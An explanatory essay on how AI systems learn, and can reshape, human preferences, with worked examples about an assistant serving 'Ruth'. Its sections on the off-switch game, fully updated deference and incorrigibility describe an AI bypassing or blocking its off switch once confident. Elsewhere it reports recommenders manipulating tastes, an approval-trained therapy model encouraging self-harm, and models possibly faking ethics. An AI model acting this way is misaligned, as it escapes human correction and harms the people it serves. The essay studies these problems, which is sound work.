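The long-run recommender scores best by the usual measure, but it does so by shifting nearly everyone to the same tastes. Judged by the standards people started with, its recommendations have slightly negative value. The short-sighted recommender also shifts people's tastes, though less.

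The third recommender mostly avoids this. Carroll and colleagues describe its loss of engagement as slight, which is fair relative to the short-sighted system (a 7.5% loss) but less fair relative to the long-run system (a 30% loss). A company already using the long-run system might be reluctant to switch.

These results depend on how the simulated people work. Carroll and colleagues took their account of changing tastes from economics and deliberately chose a setting in which the recommender would act on its incentive. They say the results may not carry over to real users, whose tastes also depend on their beliefs about the world. They cite earlier research in which changing what people saw on a screen altered their moods, beliefs and preferences. That research makes it plausible that a recommender could influence people in these ways, but it doesn't show that one trained for engagement has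 learned to. In 2022, they wrote that nobody had yet measured how much such manipulation happens in practice.

### Three weeks with an agreeable chatbot

Ibrahim and colleagues provide some evidence from real people. They randomly assigned 1,364 people to an agreeable AI, a neutral one, a challenging one or no AI. Those with an AI talked to it every other day for three weeks about topics such as their relationships, careers and habits.

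People generally preferred to take their problems to close friends and family. The agreeable AI reduced this preference by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale compared with the neutral one. By the end, its users were nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask those close to them. They were also less satisfied with their social lives, at 5.51 points compared with 5.70. Both effects are small, about a fifth of the normal spread between people.

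Several of the changes one might fear didn't show up. People with the agreeable AI spent as much time with others as people with the neutral one did, and felt about as well understood by them. They were no less humble about their opinions and no more likely to think themselves better than average. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with an agreeable AI about a conflict didn't make them blame the other person more. (Cheng and colleagues found that agreement made people surer that they were right, but their comparison was with an AI that disapproved.)

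The shift in where people would go for advice is the closest thing here to a change in what people want, but it isn't obviously manipulation. If a better bakery opened on Ruth's street, she would go to it more often, and nobody would say that the baker had tampered with her preferences. The shift also appeared early and then persisted, which looks more like people discovering something they enjoy than a slow change in their tastes. The fall in satisfaction is harder to explain this way, because the people around them hadn't changed. Ibrahim and colleagues attribute part of it to the AI making people feel almost as understood as friends and family do.

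The study measured people only during the weeks they were using the AI, so it can't show whether any effects lasted after they stopped. The researchers had also instructed the AI to be agreeable, so the study shows only how an agreeable AI affects people. Williams and colleagues show that training on approval can produce such an AI.

### Training people to fit the model

Developers can also deliberately influence people to choose the way the model of them assumes. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* and argue that it can help.

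In their game, a vehicle loses 1 point for every move and gains 1 for each coin and 50 for reaching a marker. Suppose it starts ten moves from the marker. In one clip, it makes three moves away from the marker and collects two coins, for a total of −1. In another, it makes three moves toward the marker, for a total of −3. The usual formula for learning from comparisons adds up the points within each clip, so it predicts that a person will prefer the first clip 88% of the time.

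But the first vehicle is now 13 moves away and can finish with 36 points at most, while the second can still finish with 40. A person who judges the clips by regret, meaning how far each one falls short of the best possible play, has a reason to prefer the second. The same formula applied to regret predicts that she will choose it 98% of the time. Both answers are reasonable and come from the same wants, so a program that assumes the wrong method of judging will get those wants wrong.

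The researchers tried to push people toward one method or the other.

| What the researchers did | People per group | Moved people toward judging by points? | Moved people toward judging by regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the points or the regret for each clip | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught people to calculate it | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught them in one game and tested them in another | 10 | Yes | No |
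| Changed only the wording of the question | 9 | Slightly | No significant effect |

The wording ranged from "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to "Which path reflects better decision-making?" In a version of the game with random teleportation, neither of two reworded questions significantly moved people toward its intended method, and one moved them toward the other method.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that steering people toward the program's assumptions doesn't change what they want, only how they report it. Any question influences the answer, so designers may as well ask one that the program can interpret correctly. In most of the experiments, the program learned a better reward function from people who had been steered this way.

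In one important exception, people who had learned to judge by points fitted the points model much better than untrained people did, yet the program learned a worse reward function from them. The researchers attribute this to the limits of what such judgements can reveal about a reward function. So when people learn to behave like a model, it can predict them better while designers learn less about what those people want.

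It is easy to accept that people's wants stayed the same in a game, because the researchers had taught everyone the scoring rules. This would be harder to check for a chatbot. If raters spend months learning to judge replies by a company's standard, nobody has a list of their original preferences to compare with the new ones. The method is also less relevant to chatbots that are rewarded for one reply at a time, since the different ways of judging then mostly give the same results. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect it to matter more as language models train on longer tasks.

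### From an incentive to a lasting change

An influence incentive is a property of an objective, so the proof that Bob's AI has one doesn't depend on any trained system. The experiments show that training can produce systems that act on such incentives, at least within a short conversation. Williams and colleagues also tried conversations of up to ten turns, where one might expect subtler manipulation, but training became unstable and the models did no more harm than with one or two turns. They found nothing like an assistant that spends 500 days getting Ruth to love omelettes. That may be because such a strategy is hard to discover, or because the training method was too weak to find it.

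To show a lasting change in what real people want, researchers would have to train one assistant on its users' approval and another without it, randomly assign people to them, and measure what those people want before they start, while they use it and some months after they stop. OpenAI did something like the first step in April 2025, on a product with 500 million weekly users, but withdrew the update within days. Its trial had recorded thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and usage, none of which can distinguish giving users what they already wanted from changing what they want.

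## Would a more capable AI outgrow the crude model?

A more capable AI would predict people better, but it would act on those predictions only if its objective gave it a reason to. A capable enough assistant might notice that coffee is keeping Ruth awake, which she hasn't realized, but whether it tells her depends on what it is trying to achieve.

### The case for optimism

Many of the crude models described so far belonged to programs that had very little information about people. The program that tracked Ruth's snacks had only a tally of biscuits and fruit. A language model has learned from what people write about diets, temptation and regret, so it could suggest hiding the biscuit tin without anyone programming a theory of temptation into it. Human writing contains many of the normative assumptions that behaviour alone can't supply.

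The forum post *The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* suggests that when people care about someone, they simulate her, predict what she would want, and find it rewarding when she gets it. People also use this kind of simulation for ordinary cooperation. Two people carrying a table usually know without speaking who should take which end, because each can predict what the other would agree to. Caring adds only the desire for the other person to be satisfied for its own sake. If this is right, an AI that follows instructions well already has most of what it needs to be kind. It might even be kinder than people are, since nobody has to give it jealousy or fear.

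The post's author has a friend who collects dolls. The author doesn't care about dolls but enjoys the thought of her having them, and would want to know if she lost interest. An assistant that cared about Ruth in this way would keep checking whether she still wanted the coffee.

The author admits several difficulties. People may understand each other partly because their brains are alike, and a language model's architecture is very different, although it still simulates people fairly well. People often mispredict what someone wants even when they care about her. An AI might also learn to care about only one person or group.

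In one of the post's own examples, a servant who hates his master still has to simulate the master's wishes to avoid punishment, and he may do it very well. This is a further problem for the hypothesis, because it shows that accurate simulation can exist without care, and the hypothesis depends on care being easy to add. The evidence that it is easy is mostly introspection, plus some observations of infants and of animals in training. A commenter objected that kindness may feel simple only because the brain's complicated processing is unconscious.

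### Have language models answered the old worry?

Writers on AI risk used to illustrate the danger with a genie that, when asked to get your mother out of a burning building, might throw her out of a window. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the Disney film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Today's language models rarely misunderstand people in this way.

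Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* maintains that this should change some minds. Barnett distinguishes between three easily confused possibilities, which are that an AI understands human values, that people have an explicit function that tells them how good any outcome is, and that an AI is motivated to maximise that function. According to Barnett, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), including Yudkowsky and Soares, expected the function to be hard to build because human values are complicated. But anyone can ask GPT-4, a model from 2023, whether an outcome is good, and Barnett thinks its answers are approaching an average person's in quality.

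The post does not claim that GPT-4 cares about any of this. Barnett goes further in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*. He finds it more plausible that GPT-4's training has generalised well than that GPT-4 is faking its ethical behaviour or predicting human morality without caring about it.

Yudkowsky replied to the first post that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He said the hard part was always shaping what the AI prefers, and that complicated values make this harder because there is more to get right. A commenter summed up the optimists' answer by saying that the values now have a very short description, "call GPT and ask it what's good". A sceptic objected that dialling a random phone number and asking whoever answers also has a short description, and nobody thinks that would solve the problem. Others called the comparison unfair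 because a stranger on the phone lacks context and can't keep up, while a language model inside the AI could follow its whole train of thought.

The optimists have the stronger argument about the phone, but it shows only that the advice would be good. The AI would still need a reason to take it. One commenter, Vojta Kovarik, more usefully argues that current models do care about people's preferences and that the question is how robustly. They might also care about other things, generalise to seeking approval, or behave well only until someone puts them into a system that pursues its goals much harder. Kovarik would be more optimistic if developers could stop jailbreaks without extra filters on the model's inputs and outputs.

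Some of the disagreement is about what "human values" means. It can mean what people say they want when asked (Ruth would say coffee at eight), or what they would want after much more thought and information. GPT-4 is good evidence about the first meaning.

### Knowing what Ruth wants and being driven by it

The assistant's objective was to choose a policy $\pi$ that maximises $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat U]$. A more capable assistant is better at finding such policies and predicting their effects, but the objective doesn't require it to replace $\hat U$ with something better.

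Suppose $\hat U$ still gives one point for every morning with coffee at eight. A very capable assistant reads Ruth's calendar, sees that she has a fasting blood test, and correctly predicts that coffee would lower her real utility by 20 points. It brews the coffee anyway, because brewing scores 1 and not brewing scores 0, and the prediction doesn't change either score. People relate to evolution in a similar way. As a MIRI research agenda that Barnett quotes points out, learning that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction doesn't turn anyone against contraceptives.

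Ruth does better if the score is her own rating at the end of the day. She would mark the assistant down for ruining the blood test, so a capable assistant would skip the coffee on those five mornings. Greater capability corrects mistakes that show up in the ratings, but it also makes the assistant better at getting high ratings in other ways, such as telling Ruth not to worry about her sleep.

A trained network's objective is less clear, because nobody writes it down. Training on ratings might produce a system driven by what Ruth wants, by what she will approve of, or by some habit that happened to earn approval. These systems behave alike as long as what she approves of matches what she wants. A commenter on Barnett's post reasonably asked people who say that a model merely predicts preferences how they know this, and what they would expect to see if it were false. The most informative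 cases are those where ratings and wants differ, as they did in the therapy experiment by Williams and colleagues. Their model encouraged a few vulnerable users to harm themselves but kept giving most users sound advice, so it can't have lost the ability to give sound advice.

### A recommender that knows everything

Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, simulated a recommender that could know a user's preferences, her weaknesses, both or neither. Every day it picked one of 1,000 videos and scored a point if she watched to the end. Let $\Delta_R$ be the distance between the video and her preferences, and $\Delta_p$ the distance between the tricks it uses, such as cliffhangers, and the tricks that work on her. Then

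$$P(\text{she watches to the end}) = e^{-\Delta_R^2-\Delta_p^2}$$

Watching is worth $10-100\Delta_R^2$ to her, and doing something else is worth 0. The tricks make her more likely to watch but don't make watching worth more to her.

Suppose a documentary has $\Delta_R^2=0.05$ and $\Delta_p^2=0.6$. She would finish it 52% of the time and gain 5 points. A trashier video has $\Delta_R^2=0.15$ and $\Delta_p^2=0.05$. She would finish that one 82% of the time, so the recommender picks it, even though she would lose 5 points.

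In the simulation, two recommenders both had information about what people liked and differed only in how they used it. The first, whose information about its users was complete, got them to finish about 77% of its videos but left them with an outcome of around −2.4, meaning they would have been better off doing something else. The second always picked the video the user would like best. People finished only 46% of its choices, but their outcome was around +3.

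The systems with partial knowledge kept learning from what people watched. The one that started with only the users' preferences did less harm at first, but more as it discovered their weaknesses. The one that started with only their weaknesses exploited them as much as it could, then did less harm as it learned what they liked. Gorman and Armstrong conclude that irrationalities are more dangerous for an AI to know than preferences, and that it is better to teach it values directly. In their simulation, however, the difference shrinks with time because all the view-seeking systems converge on the same behaviour. The advice is also hard to follow for a program that learns from behaviour, because it has to know about people's mistakes. An assistant can use what it knows about temptation to help people resist it, but a shop can use the same knowledge to sell them more.

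### Games in which only the person knows the goal

If the trouble is that the AI maximises a fixed estimate, one remedy is to leave the estimate open. In an assistance game, a person and an assistant act in the same environment and receive the same reward, $R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta)$, where $a^H$ is her action and $a^R$ is the assistant's. The symbol $\theta$ stands for whatever determines what she wants. She knows it and the assistant doesn't. The assistant starts with a *prior*, a probability for each possible $\theta$, and chooses its policy to maximise

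$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}R(s_t,a^H_t,a^R_t;\theta)\Big]$$

Everything Ruth does is now evidence about $\theta$. If she might want decaf, the assistant can gain by asking. A rating is also evidence, and the assistant no longer maximises it. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) point out in *AssistanceZero* that this removes the reward for deceiving her, because a false impression of success doesn't change $\theta$.

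To learn anything about $\theta$ from what Ruth does, though, the assistant still needs a model of how people act on their wants. That model is the planner from the earlier sections, and it can be wrong in all the same ways.

### The off switch

A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, since, in Russell's phrase, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) asks whether uncertainty about the goal removes that reason. In the game, a robot can act at once and bypass the person, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let the person decide whether to switch it off.

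Suppose Ruth's assistant is considering cancelling her coffee order. It estimates a 0.6 probability that cancelling is worth +10 to her and a 0.4 probability that it is worth −10.

- Acting at once is worth $0.6\times10-0.4\times10=2$.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Deferring to Ruth is worth $0.6\times10+0.4\times0=6$, if she knows which case is true and stops the plan when it is bad.

So the assistant leaves the switch alone. Its incentive to defer is 2, the difference between the value of deferring (6) and that of the next best option (4). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this incentive is never negative when the person chooses rationally, and that it is positive whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad, because the person's decision gives the robot information it would otherwise lack.

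Now suppose the assistant becomes certain that cancelling is worth +10. Acting yields 10, and deferring to a perfectly reliable Ruth also yields 10, so deferring adds nothing. If the assistant thinks she decides wrongly 10% of the time, deferring yields only 9, and it does better to bypass her. More generally, if $p$ is the probability that the plan is good and $e$ is the chance that Ruth errs, deferring is worth

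$$10p(1-e)-10(1-p)e = 10(p-e)$$

while acting is worth $10(2p-1)$. Acting wins as soon as $p$ exceeds $1-e$.

| Probability that the plan is good | Acting at once | Deferring, if Ruth never errs | Deferring, if Ruth errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 0.80 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| 0.90 | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 1.00 | 10 | 10 | 9 |

The assistant stops deferring once it trusts its own judgement more than hers. Sometimes it is right to do so, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where the toddler shouldn't have an off switch. But the assistant makes the same calculation when its confidence comes from a bad model.

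It also assumes that the person is informed, but Ruth doesn't know that coffee keeps her awake. She would presumably veto the plan in either case, so deferring to her would be worth 0, and the assistant would cancel the order without asking even if it were only 60% confident. It should obviously tell her about the coffee and then ask, but the game doesn't include that option.

Designers can't solve this by making the assistant extremely unsure of itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that an underconfident robot is not much use, while an overconfident one is hard to correct, and that this tradeoff gets worse as the robot has more actions to choose from. Their analysis of human error assumed that the robot's belief is bell-shaped and that people choose according to the noisy-choice formula. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops both assumptions as typically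 unrealistic and shows that, for any beliefs and any kind of irrationality, five statistics determine what the robot does.

### Fully updated deference

In the game, the robot can learn whether its plan is good only by giving the person a chance to press the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this as an important limitation. If the robot had another source of information, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself.

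Suppose the assistant could block its off switch, read Ruth's sleep tracker for a month and learn for certain whether cancelling the coffee would help. It would then cancel only if that were worth +10, for an expected value of $0.6\times10=6$. Deferring to a Ruth who errs 10% of the time is worth 5, so the assistant gains by blocking the switch even though it is very uncertain when it does so.

Researchers at MIRI call this the problem of fully updated deference. An uncertain AI has a reason to learn from people, which is different from a reason to obey them. Once it has learned all it expects to learn, it acts on its best estimate like any other maximiser. Because it can predict this, it also has a reason to protect itself until then.

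If its final estimate is right, Ruth may not lose much. But people would most need the switch when the estimate is wrong. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post about the dispute between MIRI and Russell's group, imagines an AI that has concluded that people want a universe full of paperclips in their favourite colour. It is unsure about the colour, so it asks, and when they say red, it goes ahead with red paperclips. The AI is uncertain and learns from people, but it never considers that they might not want paperclips.

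### A truth with probability zero

A learner that updates by Bayes' rule gives each hypothesis a new probability proportional to its old one:

$$P(\theta\mid\text{evidence}) \propto P(\text{evidence}\mid\theta)\,P(\theta)$$

If the assistant gives a hypothesis $\theta$ a prior probability $P(\theta)$ of zero, no evidence can raise it. Suppose the assistant considers three equally likely hypotheses: Ruth wants strong coffee, weak coffee or coffee with milk. One week she pours three cups down the sink. The chance of this was 1% if she wants strong coffee, 2% if she wants weak coffee and 7% if she wants milk. None of the hypotheses explains her behaviour well, but the assistant is now 70% sure that she wants milk. Her behaviour would make much more sense if she would rather sleep, but the assistant didn't include that hypothesis, so its probability stays at zero.

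Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how such mistakes can defeat an off switch. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is another name for an assistance game.) The examples use a programming error in the reward function, though Carey notes that, with trivial changes, a wrong prior causes the same problem. An AI can choose a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth $2-52\theta$, where $\theta$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In one case in ten, someone has typed a plus instead of the minus, and the AI believes the risky action is worth 2 or 54. It then takes that action whatever the person tells it and whatever it learns about $\theta$. The person therefore loses 50 points in 5% of games, or 2.5 per game on average, and can't make up the loss in the other games because the most she can win is 2.

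An off switch doesn't help if the AI can choose whether to obey it, because the faulty version calculates that shutting down would be a mistake. Hard-wiring the AI to obey helps because the person can then order the safe action followed by a shutdown. This earns 1 point when the AI works and 0 when it is faulty, for an average of 0.9. But if the faulty version can avoid situations in which the switch works, it will. Carey therefore wants a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, so that it works even if the rest of the system is full of errors.

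In a reply published in the blog post, Russell says that an AI being certain of something so wrong "should never happen". He argues that it could happen only if designers gave every other possibility a probability of zero, which they shouldn't do. Carey had already answered that reasoning about every possible world and set of values is intractable, so designers will have to use approximations, which can leave out the truth.

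Russell and three colleagues had examined this in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017). A robot whose model leaves out something the person cares about is less obedient than it should be, while one whose model includes irrelevant extras is more obedient. They sensibly recommend erring toward the richer model, but this doesn't show a designer what is missing. They also propose having the robot obey at first and take initiative later only if it has predicted the person's orders well. Carey describes a case that this test misses. Suppose Ruth always orders decaf, but her assistant's software has a single entry for coffee. The assistant correctly predicts "coffee" every day, passes the test, and then serves her regular coffee.

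Russell also argues that a near miss would be good enough. If the AI's closest hypothesis still gives people 99.9% of the possible utility, they will be far better off than without the AI. That is true, but it defines a near miss by its results, and designers would have to recognise one beforehand. Skalse and Abate showed that a reward function can be numerically very close to the right one and still rank the options in the opposite order. Yudkowsky expects that any rule people currently know how to write down would lead to a result very far from what they value.

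Russell's better point is that learning what people want is easier than writing it down, just as writing a program to calculate the square root of a trillion-digit number is easier than guessing it. Yudkowsky agrees that this is progress toward an AI that gets people's wants right, but says it doesn't help anyone switch off an AI that has got them wrong. The blog post's author thinks that who is right depends on whether the AI could end up with a wrong model that nothing can correct. That seems right, and neither side has a proof about realistic systems. *Human Control* (2023) gives four conditions under which an assistant in such a game does shut down when it should. Two of them are that the person never asks for an unnecessary shutdown and that the assistant knows what she has observed.

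### Building houses in Minecraft

Until recently, researchers had tried assistance games only in tiny settings, usually with ten or so possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built one with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. A person builds a house in a version of the video game Minecraft while an assistant, which can't see the plan, tries to help. Placing or removing a block correctly earns 1 point, and doing so incorrectly loses 1.

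A standard training method failed because the assistant's early guesses were mostly wrong and lost it points, so it learned to do almost nothing. The team's method, AssistanceZero, trains a network to predict the plan and the person's next action, then uses those predictions to search for a good move, as chess programs do. With a simulated person, this assistant built about 27% of the house and reduced the person's actions from 200 to 158.

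To train it, the team needed a model of the person, and they compared eight. Here is how much of the house some of these models completed alone, compared with real people.

| Model of the person | After 5 minutes | After 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises reward (AlphaZero) | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Imitates recorded players | 17% | 41% | 71% |
| Imitates players and plans ahead | 44% | 75% | 91% |
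| Real people | 42% | 80% | 95% |

The reward maximiser was much too fast and predicted people's individual moves badly. The imitator predicted them best, but its small errors accumulated and it fell behind. Combining imitation with planning worked well overall, even though the recordings covered only 18 sessions with five people. Encouragingly, the model of a person didn't have to be perfect to train a useful assistant.

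Real players then rated that assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. The first assistant also learned from corrections. In one case it built the walls too high, and after the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

The study shows that computers can solve large assistance games, which many researchers had doubted. It doesn't test the harder part of the dispute, because the players had the blueprint in front of them and knew exactly what they wanted, and every goal was an arrangement of blocks that the assistant's network could represent. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest using the same approach for chatbots, with one language model playing a user who has a written task and another judging whether the chatbot completed it. They expect this to encourage clarifying questions and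 discourage deception, but the task would include Ruth's sleep only if somebody wrote it into the description.

### Do newer models follow people's intentions better?

On ordinary requests, newer models clearly understand people better than the systems behind the genie stories. But more capable models aren't consistently better at imitating users, and in 2026 Cheng and colleagues still found leading chatbots siding with people who were in the wrong. That result doesn't show whether the chatbots misjudged the quarrels or judged them correctly and sided with the user anyway.

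Barnett accepts that smarter-than-human AIs won't necessarily be easy to align just because GPT-4 was, but still counts GPT-4 as significant evidence that they might be.

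## Should AI aim at something other than satisfied preferences?

An AI should probably aim at something more than satisfied preferences. People who can't get what they want sometimes come to want less, so an AI could satisfy someone completely by lowering her expectations. Researchers have proposed other aims that make this less rewarding, but all of them need some model of the person.

### Sour grapes

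The social theorist Jon Elster named *Sour Grapes* (1983) after the fable of a fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. The book discusses *adaptive preferences*, which are wants that adjust, without a person noticing, to what she can get. If satisfying wants is all that matters, fencing off the grapes does the fox no harm, since he no longer wants any. Elster thought this was a reason not to judge a society only by how well it satisfies people's wants. He didn't object to people changing their wants by learning from experience or by deliberately trying to want less, as Stoics and Buddhists do.

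The economist Amartya Sen applied similar reasoning to poverty. People who have long been deprived often learn to enjoy small comforts and stop hoping for more, so a measure based on their wants makes them look better off than they are. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), Sen discusses a survey near Calcutta in 1944, just after the Bengal famine, in which widowers complained of poor health far more often than widows did, but he doesn't conclude that the widows were healthier. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes malnourished women in southern India who had no reliable clean water and apparently saw nothing wrong with their situation until a government programme encouraged them to question it.

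This can happen without anyone lying. Suppose Ruth sings in a choir across town on Thursdays, and half the lifts she asks her assistant to arrange fall through. If the assistant tried less hard to find lifts and kept suggesting an evening in with the radio, she might come to prefer that. Its share of satisfied requests would then rise, as it did with the soufflés, but this time Ruth would have stopped wanting the lifts as well as asking for them.

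An AI could instead aim at what a person would want if she knew more, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider a partial solution. This works for the coffee, because Ruth would presumably ask for less if she knew why she was sleeping badly. It doesn't help with the choir, because she isn't missing any information. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that a want adapted to someone's circumstances is no more informed or rational than the one it replaced.

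The usual objection is that discounting wants like these is paternalistic. Ruth says she enjoys her evenings in, and most people would hate to live with an AI that overruled them because of how they came to want something. Almost everyone's wants have adapted to their circumstances. A man who loses the use of his legs and builds a good life around what he can still do hasn't been fooled, and telling him that his contentment doesn't count would be insulting.

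That is a good reason not to make Ruth go to choir practice, but it is a weak defence of the assistant's score. Designers can respect her new preference without rewarding the assistant for producing it. Sen and Nussbaum have a related answer for governments, which is to make sure that people have real opportunities and then let them choose, so that everyone has enough food, for example, but anyone can still choose to fast.

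### Norms for a good assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that each AI system follow norms that suit its job and that the people it affects have agreed on. A self-driving car would follow the rules of the road, while a general-purpose assistant would try to meet an ideal of good assistance. On their account, a good assistant admits when it is unsure what someone wants and leaves hard choices to her. It sometimes puts her values ahead of her immediate requests. It lets those values change through exploration, reflection or even drift, but doesn't manipulate them. It may also refuse to help her harm others.

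They argue that developers already do something like this but describe it wrongly. A rater who compares two answers is usually judging which one better meets a standard such as helpfulness or truthfulness, even though she might personally enjoy the other one more. Her choices are evidence about the standard that the system should meet.

For systems that affect many people, agreement would replace adding up everyone's preferences. In one example, most users say they would enjoy a chatbot that can produce copyrighted short stories. A simple count would favour the chatbot, but an agreement could give the copyright holders a veto.

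In Ruth's case, people might agree that an assistant shouldn't talk anyone out of a request because the request is difficult. Wearing Ruth down would then break the rule, even if she ended up happy. In principle, this prevents the assistant from succeeding by changing people. It also makes a trivial model of Ruth less useful, because the assistant has to meet a standard that doesn't come from her behaviour. The rule does little about models that are too simple, since the assistant still has to learn what she wants before it can help her.

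The new weakness is that somebody has to interpret the norms. If developers train the assistant on people's judgements of how well it behaved, it can get good ratings by seeming respectful, as chatbots do by seeming helpful. The judges would also have to tell whether the assistant wore Ruth down or stood by while she lost interest. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge there is no obvious way to separate legitimate changes in someone's values from illegitimate ones.

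People may also fail to agree on norms. In that case, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using norms that people would hypothetically agree to, or letting each party run its own system when the system hardly affects anyone else. They accept that disagreement is more dangerous when a system seriously harms outsiders, but they think people will agree on norms far more easily than on how to weigh different people's preferences against each other.

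They are probably right about that, but the case of Sen's widows shows a problem with basing norms on any agreement. People who expect little may settle for little, and the norms then reflect their adaptive preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want standards that nobody could reasonably reject, but that helps only if someone notices that the widows have grounds to object.

### Limits on how an AI may change someone

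In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran keep the aim of improving a person's life but limit how an AI may change her along the way. They call these limits *meta-preferences*.

At each step $t$, let $x_t$ be the state of the world, $\theta_t$ the person's preferences and $b_t$ her beliefs about the world. Her preferences have several layers, from passing urges to lasting values. The AI chooses an action $a_t$, and $m_t$ is the way the system presents things, such as the wording of a question. Together these determine the probabilities of what comes next:

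$$(x_{t+1},\theta_{t+1},b_{t+1}) \sim P(\,\cdot \mid x_t,\theta_t,b_t,a_t,m_t)$$

The AI tries to maximise the person's estimated well-being over the whole sequence of steps, counting both objective flourishing and satisfied preferences. It may use only policies that respect five limits.

- Inner coherence: the conflict between the layers of her preferences, added up over time, stays below a threshold.
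- Reflective endorsement: when she looks back from the end, her dissatisfaction with what happened stays below a threshold.
- Bounded influence: her preferences stay close to what they would have been under some baseline policy.
- Epistemic integrity: factual errors that shape her preferences don't grow, on average.
- Empowerment under uncertainty: the less sure the AI is of what she wants, the more it protects her future options.

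Most of these would let the assistant talk Ruth out of the choir. Giving it up would reduce the conflict between her wish to sing and her wish to stay in on a cold night. Afterward she would be happy with the radio and regret nothing, and the assistant wouldn't have told her anything false.

Bounded influence is more likely to stop the assistant. Let $\Delta_t$ be the distance between her expected preferences under the assistant's policy and under the baseline. The limit requires

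$$\sum_t \Delta_t \le B \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Delta_t \le \delta_{\max}\ \text{ for every } t$$

Suppose Ruth's enthusiasm for the choir would stay at 0.8 under the baseline, and the assistant lowers it by 0.02 a week. If $\delta_{\max}=0.1$ and $B=1$, the assistant has to stop after five weeks, when her enthusiasm has fallen to 0.7. It can't keep her there for long, because the gap of 0.1 counts against the budget $B$ every week and uses it up by week 12.

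Kanwal and Tran intend $\delta_{\max}$ to limit the speed of change, but their formula limits the gap from the baseline, so a sudden drop of 0.1 is as acceptable as a gradual one. The formula also ignores direction, so an assistant that made Ruth love the choir more by finding her reliable lifts would use up the budget in the same way as one that made her love it less.

The choice of baseline matters even more. Without any assistant, Ruth might have given up the choir because she had no lift. If that is the baseline, an assistant that wears her down at the same pace counts as having no influence on her. Kanwal and Tran say that the right baseline depends on the setting, and that for a teaching system it might be a human tutor. They also admit that a baseline of not intervening is inadequate when people's existing preferences reflect discrimination or addiction, as they do in many of the cases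 that worried Sen and Nussbaum.

The paper contains no experiment. Kanwal and Tran chose the five limits themselves, drawing on research in psychology and economics, and didn't ask people what changes to themselves they would accept. They give formulas for the first four limits but don't specify the thresholds, the distance measure or the baseline. As it stands, the proposal limits how far the AI can succeed by changing people, but the AI could still succeed with a trivial or crude model of them because it still maximises an estimate.

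### Keeping options open

An AI could avoid asking what Ruth wants by protecting her ability to get whatever she might want. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, proposed that an assistant should increase a person's control over her surroundings instead of guessing her goal. Researchers call this kind of control *empowerment*. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, measure it by how much a person's action $a$ tells an observer about a later situation $s^+$:

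$$I(a;s^+) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{P(s^+\mid a)}{P(s^+)}\right]$$

The value is measured in bits and is zero if nothing she does makes any difference. The assistant maximises the sum of these values over time, giving later ones less weight.

Suppose that on Thursdays Ruth either asks for a lift to the choir or stays in, and consider only where she spends the evening.

| How often the lift comes | How often Ruth asks for it | Empowerment given how she behaves | Highest possible empowerment |
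|---|---|---|---|
| Always | Half the time | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Always | One week in ten | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| Always | Every week | 0 | 1.00 |
| Half the time | Half the time | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Never | Half the time | 0 | 0 |

Earlier researchers mostly used the measure in the last column, which assumes people behave in whatever way would give the highest value. Myers and colleagues use *effective empowerment*, the other measure, because an AI can estimate it by watching what people do.

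Both measures are a big improvement on counting satisfied requests because they give the assistant a reason to make the lifts reliable. Under effective empowerment, the assistant would also lose points if Ruth went from asking half the time to never asking. But it would lose just as many if she came to love the choir and went every week, because in this small example it scores highest when she is undecided about going.

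Myers and colleagues prove that, if the assistant looks far enough ahead, higher effective empowerment raises the guaranteed minimum of the person's average reward. The proof assumes that she follows the noisy-choice formula and can eventually reach any situation. It also assumes that her possible wants are spread evenly over all situations, so singing in the choir counts no more than standing in the cellar.

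Myers and colleagues tested the method in Overcooked, the video game with the onion soups, and it did well. In a cramped kitchen it scored 91, compared with 39 for an assistant that inferred its partner's reward function and 69 for one that acted at random. The partners were programs trained to imitate people, and the researchers didn't test the assistant with real people.

Because the assistant never estimates what Ruth wants, it can't go wrong by using a trivial model in which she wants nothing, or a crude one that mistakes what she wants. But this approach introduces a conflict between having options and using them. As Myers and colleagues point out, a family with a child has far fewer choices of holiday, and nobody wants an assistant that discourages people from having children.

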